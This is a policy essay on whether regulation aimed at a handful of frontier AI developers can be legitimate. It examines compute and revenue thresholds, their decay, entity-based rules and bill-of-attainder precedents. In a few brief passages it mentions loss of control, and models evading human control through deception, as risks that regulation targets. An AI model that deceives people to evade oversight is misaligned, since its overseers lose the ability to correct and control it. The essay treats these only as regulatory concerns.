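# Legitimate and binding rules for frontier AI developers when only a few firms are regulated

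## The few regulated firms and what makes a rule legitimate

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The European Union and three American states have enacted duties specifically for them, and the US federal government has begun to intervene in their releases. There are so few of these companies that anyone who follows the industry can name them. This makes them an odd subject for legislation, because people ordinarily expect a law to address everyone who does a certain thing, whoever they are. It is not obvious that a rule for a handful of known companies can meet that expectation, or why else the companies should obey it and the public should trust it.

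### Who the frontier developers are

As of late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A wider list is not much longer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gave examples of frontier models as of March 2025 from eight companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Newer models have since displaced those examples.

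The class of regulated firms is small because entry is expensive. To train a model, a developer uses computers to adjust billions of internal numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a primer from a Washington think tank, likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Lawmakers have set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros. If all eight billion people alive did one sum every second, they would need about 400 million years to reach 10^26.

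*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, says that only the largest training runs reach that figure. But compute is a rough proxy for capability. Better methods let a developer get the same capability from less compute, so a model can be at the frontier without reaching that figure.

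It is hard to say exactly how many firms each law covers, partly because few companies have publicly said they passed 10^26 FLOP, according to an article on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary. The American statutes probably cover a handful. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the California act's definitions target a "select set of developers", and the act's heaviest duties fall only on those that also have very large revenues. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models.

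The number of regulated firms may grow. The JD Supra article cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company can train many models, so the number of firms should rise more slowly. The projection also matters less if the threshold changes. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the state's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year and recommend updates. If legislators keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, they will be choosing to keep the regulated class small.

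These laws and the arguments about them also refer to safety frameworks and licences. A safety framework is a document stating which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under ARI's proposal, a framework would have to cover five kinds of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control over the model. For each risk, the developer would state how it tests, what result triggers a response, and when it will notify the federal authorities. A licence is official permission that a company must obtain before it trains or releases a model. Under a framework, a developer can go ahead without waiting for permission, so long as it publishes its promises and keeps them.

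The rules in force vary by jurisdiction. In the EU, the AI Act places extra duties on models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and Third Way notes that the European Commission can designate models below that line case by case. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York has its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Its statute adds yearly audits by independent third parties, as Edinger reported in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes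 all three state laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Federal officials have opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and have acted by executive decision. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria", and in June the government had issued an order to a single company, Anthropic. ARI wants a statute, so it has an interest in making current practice look improvised, but unpublished criteria are hard to defend on any view of what law is.

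### Legitimacy, and for whom

The word "legitimate" has two meanings, and people arguing about AI regulation switch between them. In the normative sense, a government is legitimate if it has the right to make binding rules. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if the people affected believe it has that right. Polls can measure the belief, but establishing the right takes legal or philosophical argument. Either can exist without the other, since people may resent a rule that a legislature had the right to make or support an order that no official had the authority to give.

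The beliefs of both the regulated firms and the public also count. The firms bear the costs, can sue, and hold information that a regulator cannot easily get without their cooperation. The rules are meant to protect the public, but almost none of its members will ever read a safety framework. A rule that reassures one audience may alarm the other. A mild standard that the firms helped to draft will suit them but may look to everyone else like a private arrangement. A harsh order against an unpopular company could please most voters and frighten every other developer.

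The public is also divided. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% said they were worried about generative AI and 17% pessimistic, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. Because these answers concern the technology and not whom Californians would trust to govern it, they aren't a mandate for any particular regulator.

### What a rule must be like

On the normative side, lawyers have a standard checklist. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964), in *The Morality of Law*, told the story of a King Rex who sets out to be a great lawgiver and fails in eight different ways. From the failures Fuller drew eight requirements. Harmon (2025), in *Declaring Law*, glosses them along these lines:

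1. Generality: laws take the form of general rules.
2. Publicity: the lawmaker publishes them.
3. Prospectivity: they do not make yesterday's lawful conduct unlawful today.
4. Clarity: people can understand them.
5. Consistency: they do not contradict one another.
6. Feasibility: people are able to comply.
7. Constancy: they do not change too fast.
8. Congruence: officials administer and enforce them as written.

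H.L.A. Hart, the English philosopher and Fuller's chief opponent, replied that these are only rules of efficiency. Hart said that instructions for poisoning people could satisfy all eight, and nobody would call those a morality. Fuller answered that judging someone by a secret or retroactive rule insults their dignity as a responsible agent. This answer is somewhat weaker when the party judged is a corporation, but AI companies' employees and investors do plan around the rules. The public also has a stake, because officials who can use unpublished rules against Google can also use them to excuse it quietly.

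Three requirements matter most when a law covers only a few firms. Generality means that a rule addresses a class defined by features and does not name particular persons. Prospectivity means that people can know the rule before they act. Equal application means that officials treat like cases alike. Fuller's list does not include equal application. The closest item is congruence, which compares what officials do with the text of the rule, whereas equal application compares how they treat one firm with how they treat another. If a rule requires only "adequate" tests, an official who demands six months of testing from one developer and six weeks from an otherwise identical one may satisfy congruence but not equal application.

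The requirement that rules be general still allows some orders to particular people, since no government could work without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) gives the usual reading by quoting the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that "open and relatively stable general rules" should guide the making of particular ones. Procedure matters as well as form. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that Fuller's list needs a companion list of procedural principles that give people a hearing at which to put their case.

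In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the Austrian-born economist and political philosopher Friedrich Hayek offered a test for when a general rule may treat one group differently from the rest. A law may single out a group by a property that only its members have, provided that people inside and outside the group both recognise the distinction as justified. A person's opinion of the distinction should not depend on which side of the line they are on. Hayek did not require unanimity, and he took majority support on both sides as good evidence that the distinction serves both. Under his test, a distinction is a privilege if only the insiders favour it and discrimination if only the outsiders do.

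Rules for frontier developers could fail this test in two ways. If the public and the smaller developers want a costly duty that every large developer rejects, the duty looks like discrimination. A licence that the leading companies welcome because newcomers cannot afford it would be a privilege, even if it looked burdensome on paper. The test is also unreliable with so few insiders, because two companies out of three make a majority and each company has a commercial interest in how the rule affects the others.

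*The Rule of Law and Equality* offers a version of the generality requirement that does not depend on how many parties a rule covers. It holds that a distinction violates generality if public reasons cannot justify it to everyone concerned. Public reasons are, roughly, those that people can share despite their different creeds and interests. This seems the better test when only a few firms are regulated. If a developer's model could help someone build a biological weapon, that is a reason to impose special duties on the developer, and the developer's refusal to agree does not weaken it.

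### Why small numbers strain these ideals

Hayek's case for general rules rests on the lawgiver's ignorance. He argued that people who obey such a rule are not subject to another's will, because whoever made it did not know of them or how it would affect their plans. A legislator voting on a frontier AI bill knows which companies it would affect and will have heard from their lobbyists what it would cost them. Some proposals are explicitly aimed at such companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, as American regulators already do with firms in insurance and financial services, because rules tied to a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date.

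Drafting the bill in terms of FLOP and dollars keeps the class of regulated firms open, so a newcomer who crosses the line takes on the same duties as the incumbents. It also commits the drafter to a feature whose connection with the danger other people can examine. Both are valuable, but the drafter still knows which firms the bill will cover. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the reasons for the rule, and somebody has to check them.

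Rules are also harder to apply equally when the regulator has few cases to compare. If a tax office treats one shopkeeper harshly, that treatment can be compared with how it handled thousands of similar returns. An AI regulator might review only five safety frameworks in a year, from companies with different products and release practices. If it accepts one and rejects another, it can always point to some difference between them, and a court has too few other cases to tell whether that difference was the real reason. Under ARI's blueprint, two examiners would eventually assess each developer in each area of risk, and a marked gap between their findings would prompt a review. This is a sensible check on how examiners treat a single company, but it does not show whether they treat different companies alike.

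When only a few firms are regulated, each can also bargain for itself. One firm among thousands accepts a rule as written or works through a trade association, but a frontier developer can take its own draft to the officials in charge. ARI reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Publishing a proposal is the benign form of bargaining, because rivals and the public can read it. Private bargains are more troubling, and the government can exploit them as easily as the firms can. If officials block releases on unpublished criteria, each company must negotiate to find out what will satisfy them, and may offer concessions that no statute requires. Its competitors learn nothing from the result. Fuller distinguished law from "managerial direction", in which a superior sets the objectives and gives detailed instructions for reaching them. He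 accepted that general rules do not suit every task of government, but officials who deal with five companies day to day can easily drift from law into managerial direction.

Finally, the regulated firms hold most of the expertise. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) say that frontier companies have much of the relevant technical knowledge. They defend the California approach as one that lets the companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the claims. ARI agrees that the companies have this knowledge but draws a stricter conclusion, that developers should have input into the standards but "input is different from authorship". ARI adds that the companies also hold the evidence on how far AI now automates AI research and have reasons to keep it private. A regulator that depends on the firms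 for knowledge and evidence may come to see the problem as they do, even if no one acts in bad faith. This is one common route to regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered toward the interests of the firms it covers.

The pool of independent experts is also small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and helped to write *Trust but Verify*, has since moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the later study, is now at OpenAI, and another of its authors works for California's Office of Emergency Services. All of them finished work on the study before moving, and there is no sign that the moves influenced it. Still, ARI's blueprint includes limits on movement between examiners and the developers they examine, and in a field this small, such limits shrink the supply of people who could do the examining.

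## How a threshold selects the regulated firms

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most dangerous developers needs a threshold, a test that determines which companies have special duties. Companies must be able to apply the test to themselves, and officials must be able to check the result. The choice of test settles much of the argument about whether the rules are general, even before the duties are drafted.

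### From a danger to a number

Drafters start with the harm they want to prevent. California's SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody can determine that risk by inspecting a model, so drafters need a measurable quantity that tends to accompany it, such as training compute, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the number of users, the developer's revenue or spending, or the model's test results.

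Most regulatory thresholds for frontier AI are based on training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) gives three reasons for this choice: developers can measure compute, others can verify it, and developers can estimate it before training begins. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold can become a poor measure of risk, especially once companies have a reason to stay below it.

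Someone has to choose the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding shows that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. They discuss SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Most of its supporters defended 10^26 as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

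Whether a threshold joins its conditions with "or" or "and" matters as much as the number. In May 2024, SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* one likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final bill covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The May version would have covered capable models that needed little compute, while the final version would have exempted models above 10^26 FLOP once compute became cheap enough. Bullock and colleagues note that the cost condition changed nothing in the short term, because a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million.

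Finally, the drafters decide whose revenue counts toward the threshold and when a model becomes subject to it. A revenue test that ignored affiliates would let a large company avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. A compute test that counted only finished models would impose duties too late to affect training.

### The coverage tests

These are the main tests as they stand in late 2026, with two proposals and a Michigan bill for comparison.

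| Rule | Compute test | Money test | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Compute creates a presumption; the Commission can also designate models below the line |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | Compute alone brings light duties; both bring the full set |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Follows California's definitions |
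| ARI blueprint | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Both required |
| Michigan, House Bill 4668 | None | $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model | Both required |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, spent or planned | Money alone |

The European test is the broadest. The law classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Seven criteria guide that decision, including the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks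 of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

California divides frontier developers into two tiers. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, and a *large* frontier developer also passes the revenue test. Large developers must write and publish a safety framework, while those that meet only the compute test must provide a high-level transparency report. This spares a startup that has spent its investors' money on one big training run from having to write a framework, but the revenue test measures commercial success rather than danger. A laboratory could raise billions, sell nothing and stay in the lower tier. ARI's test would cover that laboratory because it counts training spending.

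The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 originally used a threshold that combined compute with training cost. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The legislature and governor then agreed on amendments that brought the definitions into line with California's. Illinois regulates the same kind of developer, but being regulated there costs more because the state requires yearly outside audits.

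*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, warns that five or ten more state definitions would create a patchwork that developers could hardly follow. New York has moved towards California's text, which suggests that states can avoid this, but Michigan's bill shows that they may not.

### How a compute line decays

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The paper places models and benchmarks on a single statistical scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

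Suppose that rate holds. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 divided by 6^t after t years. It will need only 10^25 when 6^t equals 10, and so:

t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

The compute needed to reach a given capability halves roughly every four and a half months. On this estimate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 became law in September 2025 took about 1.2 × 10^25 by early December 2026, close to the EU threshold of 10^25. The result depends heavily on the rate. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would take 25 months, and if it fell tenfold a year, the drop would take 12.

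Older capabilities drop below a fixed compute threshold as developers learn to reproduce them with less compute. Whether this is a defect depends on why the threshold exists. One reason to regulate frontier models is that they are new, and nobody yet knows what the most advanced systems will do. If that is the reason, it is acceptable for older capabilities to drop below the threshold, since people have had time to study them. The other reason is that some capabilities are dangerous in themselves. A model that can help a novice build a biological weapon is no safer when a later developer reproduces it with a tenth of the compute. Legislators usually give both reasons, but a single fixed threshold cannot serve both for long.

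SB 1047's May 2024 wording tied coverage to the performance of a 2024 model, so a developer could not have escaped regulation by using better methods to train an equally capable model with less compute. But if better methods cut the compute needed for that performance sixfold a year, it falls a hundredfold in about 31 months. By early 2027 the clause would have reached models of around 10^24 FLOP, including many that nobody would call frontier, and the class of regulated firms would have kept growing. A fixed compute threshold would avoid this problem but let equally capable models escape.

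### Models at the frontier but under the line

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) confirmed this forecast in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosing that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Outsiders had been guessing at such figures, and their guesses were usually too high.

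Under the European test, any of those models above 10^25 FLOP still falls within the presumption. In California, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan's disclosure was about "most" models, which leaves room for one. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, notes that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models exceeding that threshold. So Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, which must keep a safety framework. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified *frontier model*, so a model under the threshold triggers no report, even if it is among the best in the world. ARI's blueprint has a similar gap, because its standards and examinations apply to covered models.

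A developer that never crosses 10^26 FLOP would escape both schemes. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a newcomer using those methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, and one more improvement of ordinary size would bring such a model under the threshold.

Counting later training does not close the gap, although differences in the counting rules can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. SB 53 adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a model and later adds 2.5 × 10^25, the total crosses the 10^26 threshold even though neither stage does alone. This does not change the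 totals for the Claude models, since the disclosed figures already include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that backslashN reports.

The European count also includes the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. When one company modifies another's model, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the modifier as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares the many firms that make small changes to a model, but it also means that a modification that uses little compute can add a dangerous ability without making the modifier responsible for the whole model. SB 1047 would have used fixed thresholds instead, 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning and a cost above $10 million.

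### The dispute over 10^25

The obvious way to regulate more firms is to lower the threshold. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked that idea in October 2026, when a draft federal bill by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks argued on November 30 that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

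Sacks has a point about cost. If a run of 10^26 FLOP cost somewhat over $100 million in 2024, a run of 10^25 cost somewhat over $10 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and compute has become cheaper since. The duties would not be trivial. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft under which registered independent evaluators would periodically assess each lab and its frontier models. An assessment would take a far larger share of a 40-person company's budget than of Anthropic's. If the leading firms support the rule for that reason, it is a privilege in Hayek's sense.

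"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since most startups build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks's November remarks, also weakens the claim of a hundredfold gap. For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the gap is less than tenfold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses much of what Anthropic sells, even though it appears to cover only the largest developers.

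The two sides could add a second condition to the threshold instead of arguing about the number. Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Requiring both 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue would cover most of the models that California's test misses and exempt the startups. It would still miss a small company with a dangerous model, so a legislator who cares most about danger might prefer to cover that company too and give it lighter duties.

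### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie proposal to regulate large AI businesses would drop the model from the test altogether, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a legislature might count only spending on compute.

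Many people expected OpenAI's next frontier model to be a much larger version of GPT-4. The company instead released o1, which improved by "thinking" for longer before it answered. Much of its ability depended on the compute it used while answering, which a training threshold does not count. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the training-compute threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

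They also argue that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved point, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts. Some models may learn continuously while in use, and then all their computation might count as training. A covered model might also discover a better design, which the developer uses to train a powerful successor with compute below the threshold. A legislature could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have an incentive to exploit whatever rules they chose.

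Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest point is that some of the danger lies outside any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also hold one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing about pathogens, and a weaker model that knows a great deal about them. The two could be dangerous together even if each were tolerable alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore compare AI developers with banks rather than drug companies. What a drug company does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Under an entity-based rule, officials could require a company to report regularly on all its systems, without anyone having to decide when an updated model became a new one.

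One objection is that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labour and banking law. They add that evasion would be easy to spot with so few candidates. Their reply is persuasive about corporate structure but less so about accounting, because the sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with broad, roughly human-level abilities. A company that also makes phones or runs a search engine would have some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as part of that work.

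Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about a different objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. The decay calculation shows how this could happen, since a capability that comes to need a tenth of the compute also costs less money. They concede that an entity-based rule might then be inadequate, and say they have no very good answer for the systems it would miss. But they maintain that the rule would still be necessary, because the largest developers would continue to create new risks. That seems right, but an entity-based rule is a way to supervise the leading developers, and a society worried about cheap AI systems with biological expertise would need other measures as well.

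The effect of a threshold set in dollars also changes over time. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $1 billion threshold would have been more than twice Anthropic's spending in 2023, but is now about a fortieth of its annual rate. A developer whose spending quadruples every year goes from $100 million to $1 billion in 20 months. A fixed dollar threshold will therefore tend to cover more companies over time, whereas a fixed compute threshold lets capable models fall below it.

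Still, these numbers support Ball and Ramakrishnan's position in Anthropic's case. Most of the company's 2026 models fall below California's compute threshold, but any plausible spending test would cover a company that spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute.

### Testing for the capability itself

A drafter could also define regulated models by their dangerous abilities instead of by proxies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, did this in part by describing models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. For reporting duties, it used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP until officials could write something more precise, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ARI likewise expects its regulator to begin with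 compute and adopt a workable capability definition in time, with help from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A capability test has the advantage that it does not go out of date. It would cover a cheap model that could design a pathogen and exempt an expensive one that could not. But the result depends on how the test is run. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on the compute an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. A model could therefore score below a legal threshold under a low compute limit and above it under a high one. A statute that specified the score but not the compute limit would leave the tester to decide which firms are regulated.

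Pretraining loss, which the companies have begun to publish, is a possible compromise. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a lower number is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Because loss measures a result, it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Because pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, it does not reflect what models learn in that later stage, including much of their skill at science and coding.

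### Prediction, evasion and openness

A company needs to know whether a rule covers it before it acts, or even a formally prospective rule will surprise it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, directs officials who review the definitions to consider whether a developer can tell its status before training, how complex the determination is, and whether others can verify it. Status under a compute threshold is fairly predictable because developers plan training runs in advance, although a long series of updates can still push a model over the threshold. Status based on revenue from the preceding calendar year is even easier to predict. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test is a little less certain because it counts planned spending, and plans change. Status under a capability test is the hardest to predict because the relevant abilities may appear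 only during or after training.

Developers can also evade each kind of test in a different way. A developer can stop training just short of a compute line, or shift effort to the stage when the model answers questions. It can avoid an entity test by moving spending between subsidiaries or accounting categories, though auditors have long experience in finding that. Capability tests create the most harmful incentive because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a company that becomes subject to regulation when it discovers a dangerous property has a reason not to look for one. This matters a great deal while the public gets most of its information about models from their developers. It is a good reason to use compute or spending to decide which developers must test their models, and to use capability results only to decide what those developers must do next.

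New companies can enter the regulated class under all these tests, but leaving it is not always as easy. A company leaves California's upper tier if its revenue falls below the threshold, and leaves ARI's class if it stops spending on training. But California defines a frontier developer as one that *has trained* a model above the compute threshold. Under that wording, a company that has done so once remains a frontier developer even if it never trains another such model.

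Even if a class is open to new members, its threshold can be suspect, because a drafter can choose a number that includes one company and excludes a similar one. The reasons for choosing 10^26 FLOP and $500 million are mostly practical, since these figures pick out the companies legislators already had in mind. That is a weak justification for the exact figures, though perhaps a sufficient one, because the threshold has to be set somewhere. A capability threshold is better justified because it is based on the danger and would apply equally to an unknown company.

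If the government keeps the threshold secret, a company cannot predict whether it will be regulated, and its competitors cannot tell whether officials set the threshold to address a danger or to single out that company. The extreme case is a classified capability threshold, such as the one associated with Executive Order 14409. There are good reasons for secrecy, since publishing the exact tasks that make a model dangerous could help an attacker and could let developers train their models to fall just short of the threshold. The government could keep most of the benefit of secrecy by classifying only the test questions and publishing the kinds of capability it tests for, the testing budget and the consequences of a positive result. Developers would then know roughly where they stood, though they would still have to trust officials about the score.

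## When a legislature may single out particular firms

A legislature that sets thresholds to fit particular companies could name those companies instead. The US and German constitutions allow this within limits. In the United States, a statute may name a company as long as it does not punish that company. In Germany, a law that restricts basic rights may not single out one case from several similar ones. Courts in both countries have upheld statutes that listed companies or plants by name.

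### The American ban on bills of attainder

A bill of attainder was an act of the English Parliament that condemned a named person without a trial. In 1685, Parliament declared the Duke of Monmouth, who had invaded the country, guilty of treason and ordered that he "suffer pains of death". The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing such bills. Judges have extended the ban to lesser penalties, such as banishment, imprisonment and confiscation. The ban stops legislators, who answer to public opinion and do not have to hear a defence, from acting as judges.

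A law is a bill of attainder if it specifies certain people and punishes them without a judicial trial. The specificity requirement is easy to meet, so most cases depend on whether the burden is a punishment. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the pay of three named federal employees whom Congress thought subversive, and it said that the ban on such laws also protects "easily ascertainable members of a group". Leaving out the names therefore doesn't help a law avoid the ban if its targets are easy to identify, as frontier developers are. In *BellSouth Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Williams (1998) doubted that the specificity requirement "retains any real bite", because almost every law works by describing a class.

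Judges use three tests to decide that:

- **Historical:** whether the burden resembles traditional legislative punishments, including bans on working in a profession.
- **Functional:** whether the law, given the kind and severity of its burdens, can reasonably be said to serve a purpose other than punishment.
- **Motivational:** whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish.

The functional test matters most. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, explained that it helps judges detect a hidden purpose. A burden may be heavier than necessary without being a punishment, but if it is far out of proportion to the stated aim, judges may doubt that the aim is real. They consider whether a milder law would have worked as well and whether the legislature spared others who pose the same danger. The motivational test rarely decides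 a case, because a few angry speeches do not prove what a whole legislature intended.

Companies seldom win bill of attainder cases. The Supreme Court's four major decisions striking down laws as attainders all concerned people barred from their occupations, either Confederate sympathisers after the Civil War or suspected Communists in the twentieth century. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has assumed, without deciding, that the ban on attainders protects companies. Judge Tatel added that a company does not suffer from a "brand of infamy" as a person does, because its reputation is an asset and not part of anyone's emotional well-being.

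But a New York utility won in *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002). After an accident shut one of the company's nuclear reactors, the state legislature declared that the company had failed to take reasonable care and barred it from charging customers for the resulting costs. A different federal appeals court held that this was a bill of attainder. The legislature had found one company at fault for a past event and made it pay, which is a court's job. If a state responded to an AI accident in the same way, its law could be struck down for the same reason.

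### Nixon and the legitimate class of one

The leading case on laws about a single person is *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After resigning as president, Richard Nixon agreed with the official in charge of government records that his White House tapes would be destroyed when he died. Congress responded by passing a law that put his papers and tapes in government custody. Nixon objected that the law treated him differently from every other president.

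The Supreme Court replied that anyone burdened by a law can say the legislature should have defined the class more broadly. If Congress had covered all presidents, they could have asked why it left out the rest of the executive branch, and the executive branch could have asked about everyone else who held government papers. Likewise, three AI developers named in a law could ask why it omits other frontier developers. If the law covered all frontier developers, they could ask about smaller AI companies, which could in turn ask about makers of ordinary software. There is no natural level of generality, so a court has to look at why the legislature stopped where it did.

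Congress had a good reason to single out Nixon. The papers of presidents from Hoover to Johnson were already in working libraries, and only Nixon had signed an agreement that called for destroying some of his. The Court concluded that he was "a legitimate class of one". It also relied on the rest of the statute, which set up a commission to study how to preserve the records of future officials, guaranteed Nixon access to his materials, provided for compensation and gave his legal claims priority in court.

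Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but was much less comfortable with it. He wrote that "there is rarely any valid reason for such narrow legislation", and he voted to uphold the statute only because Nixon had resigned and accepted a pardon, which no other president had done. Stevens thought legislators should normally regulate an office rather than its occupant. On his view, Congress should regulate the development of dangerous models, and it would need some extraordinary fact about OpenAI to justify singling out that company.

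### The Bell companies

The closest American precedent for singling out frontier AI firms comes from telephone regulation. In 1982 the telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to give up its local networks, which became the Bell operating companies. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defined "Bell operating company" by listing twenty companies by name, along with their successors. These companies could not offer certain long-distance services until they met conditions in the Act. For four years, they could publish electronically over their own networks only through separate affiliates or joint ventures. Most of the country's more than 1,300 local telephone companies were free of these restrictions.

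The companies sued in Texas and Washington, D.C. On the last day of 1997, Joe Kendall, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the provisions were a bill of attainder, as *Public Utilities Fortnightly*'s "Texas Judge Rips Telecom Act Finds Prejudice Against Baby Bells" reported. In September 1998, in *SBC v. FCC*, Judge Jolly (1998) and two colleagues on the federal appeals court for Texas reversed his ruling because they found that the provisions were not punitive. The D.C. Circuit rejected two challenges by BellSouth that year, the first over electronic publishing, in an opinion by Judge Williams, and the second over long-distance service, in an opinion by Chief Judge Edwards.

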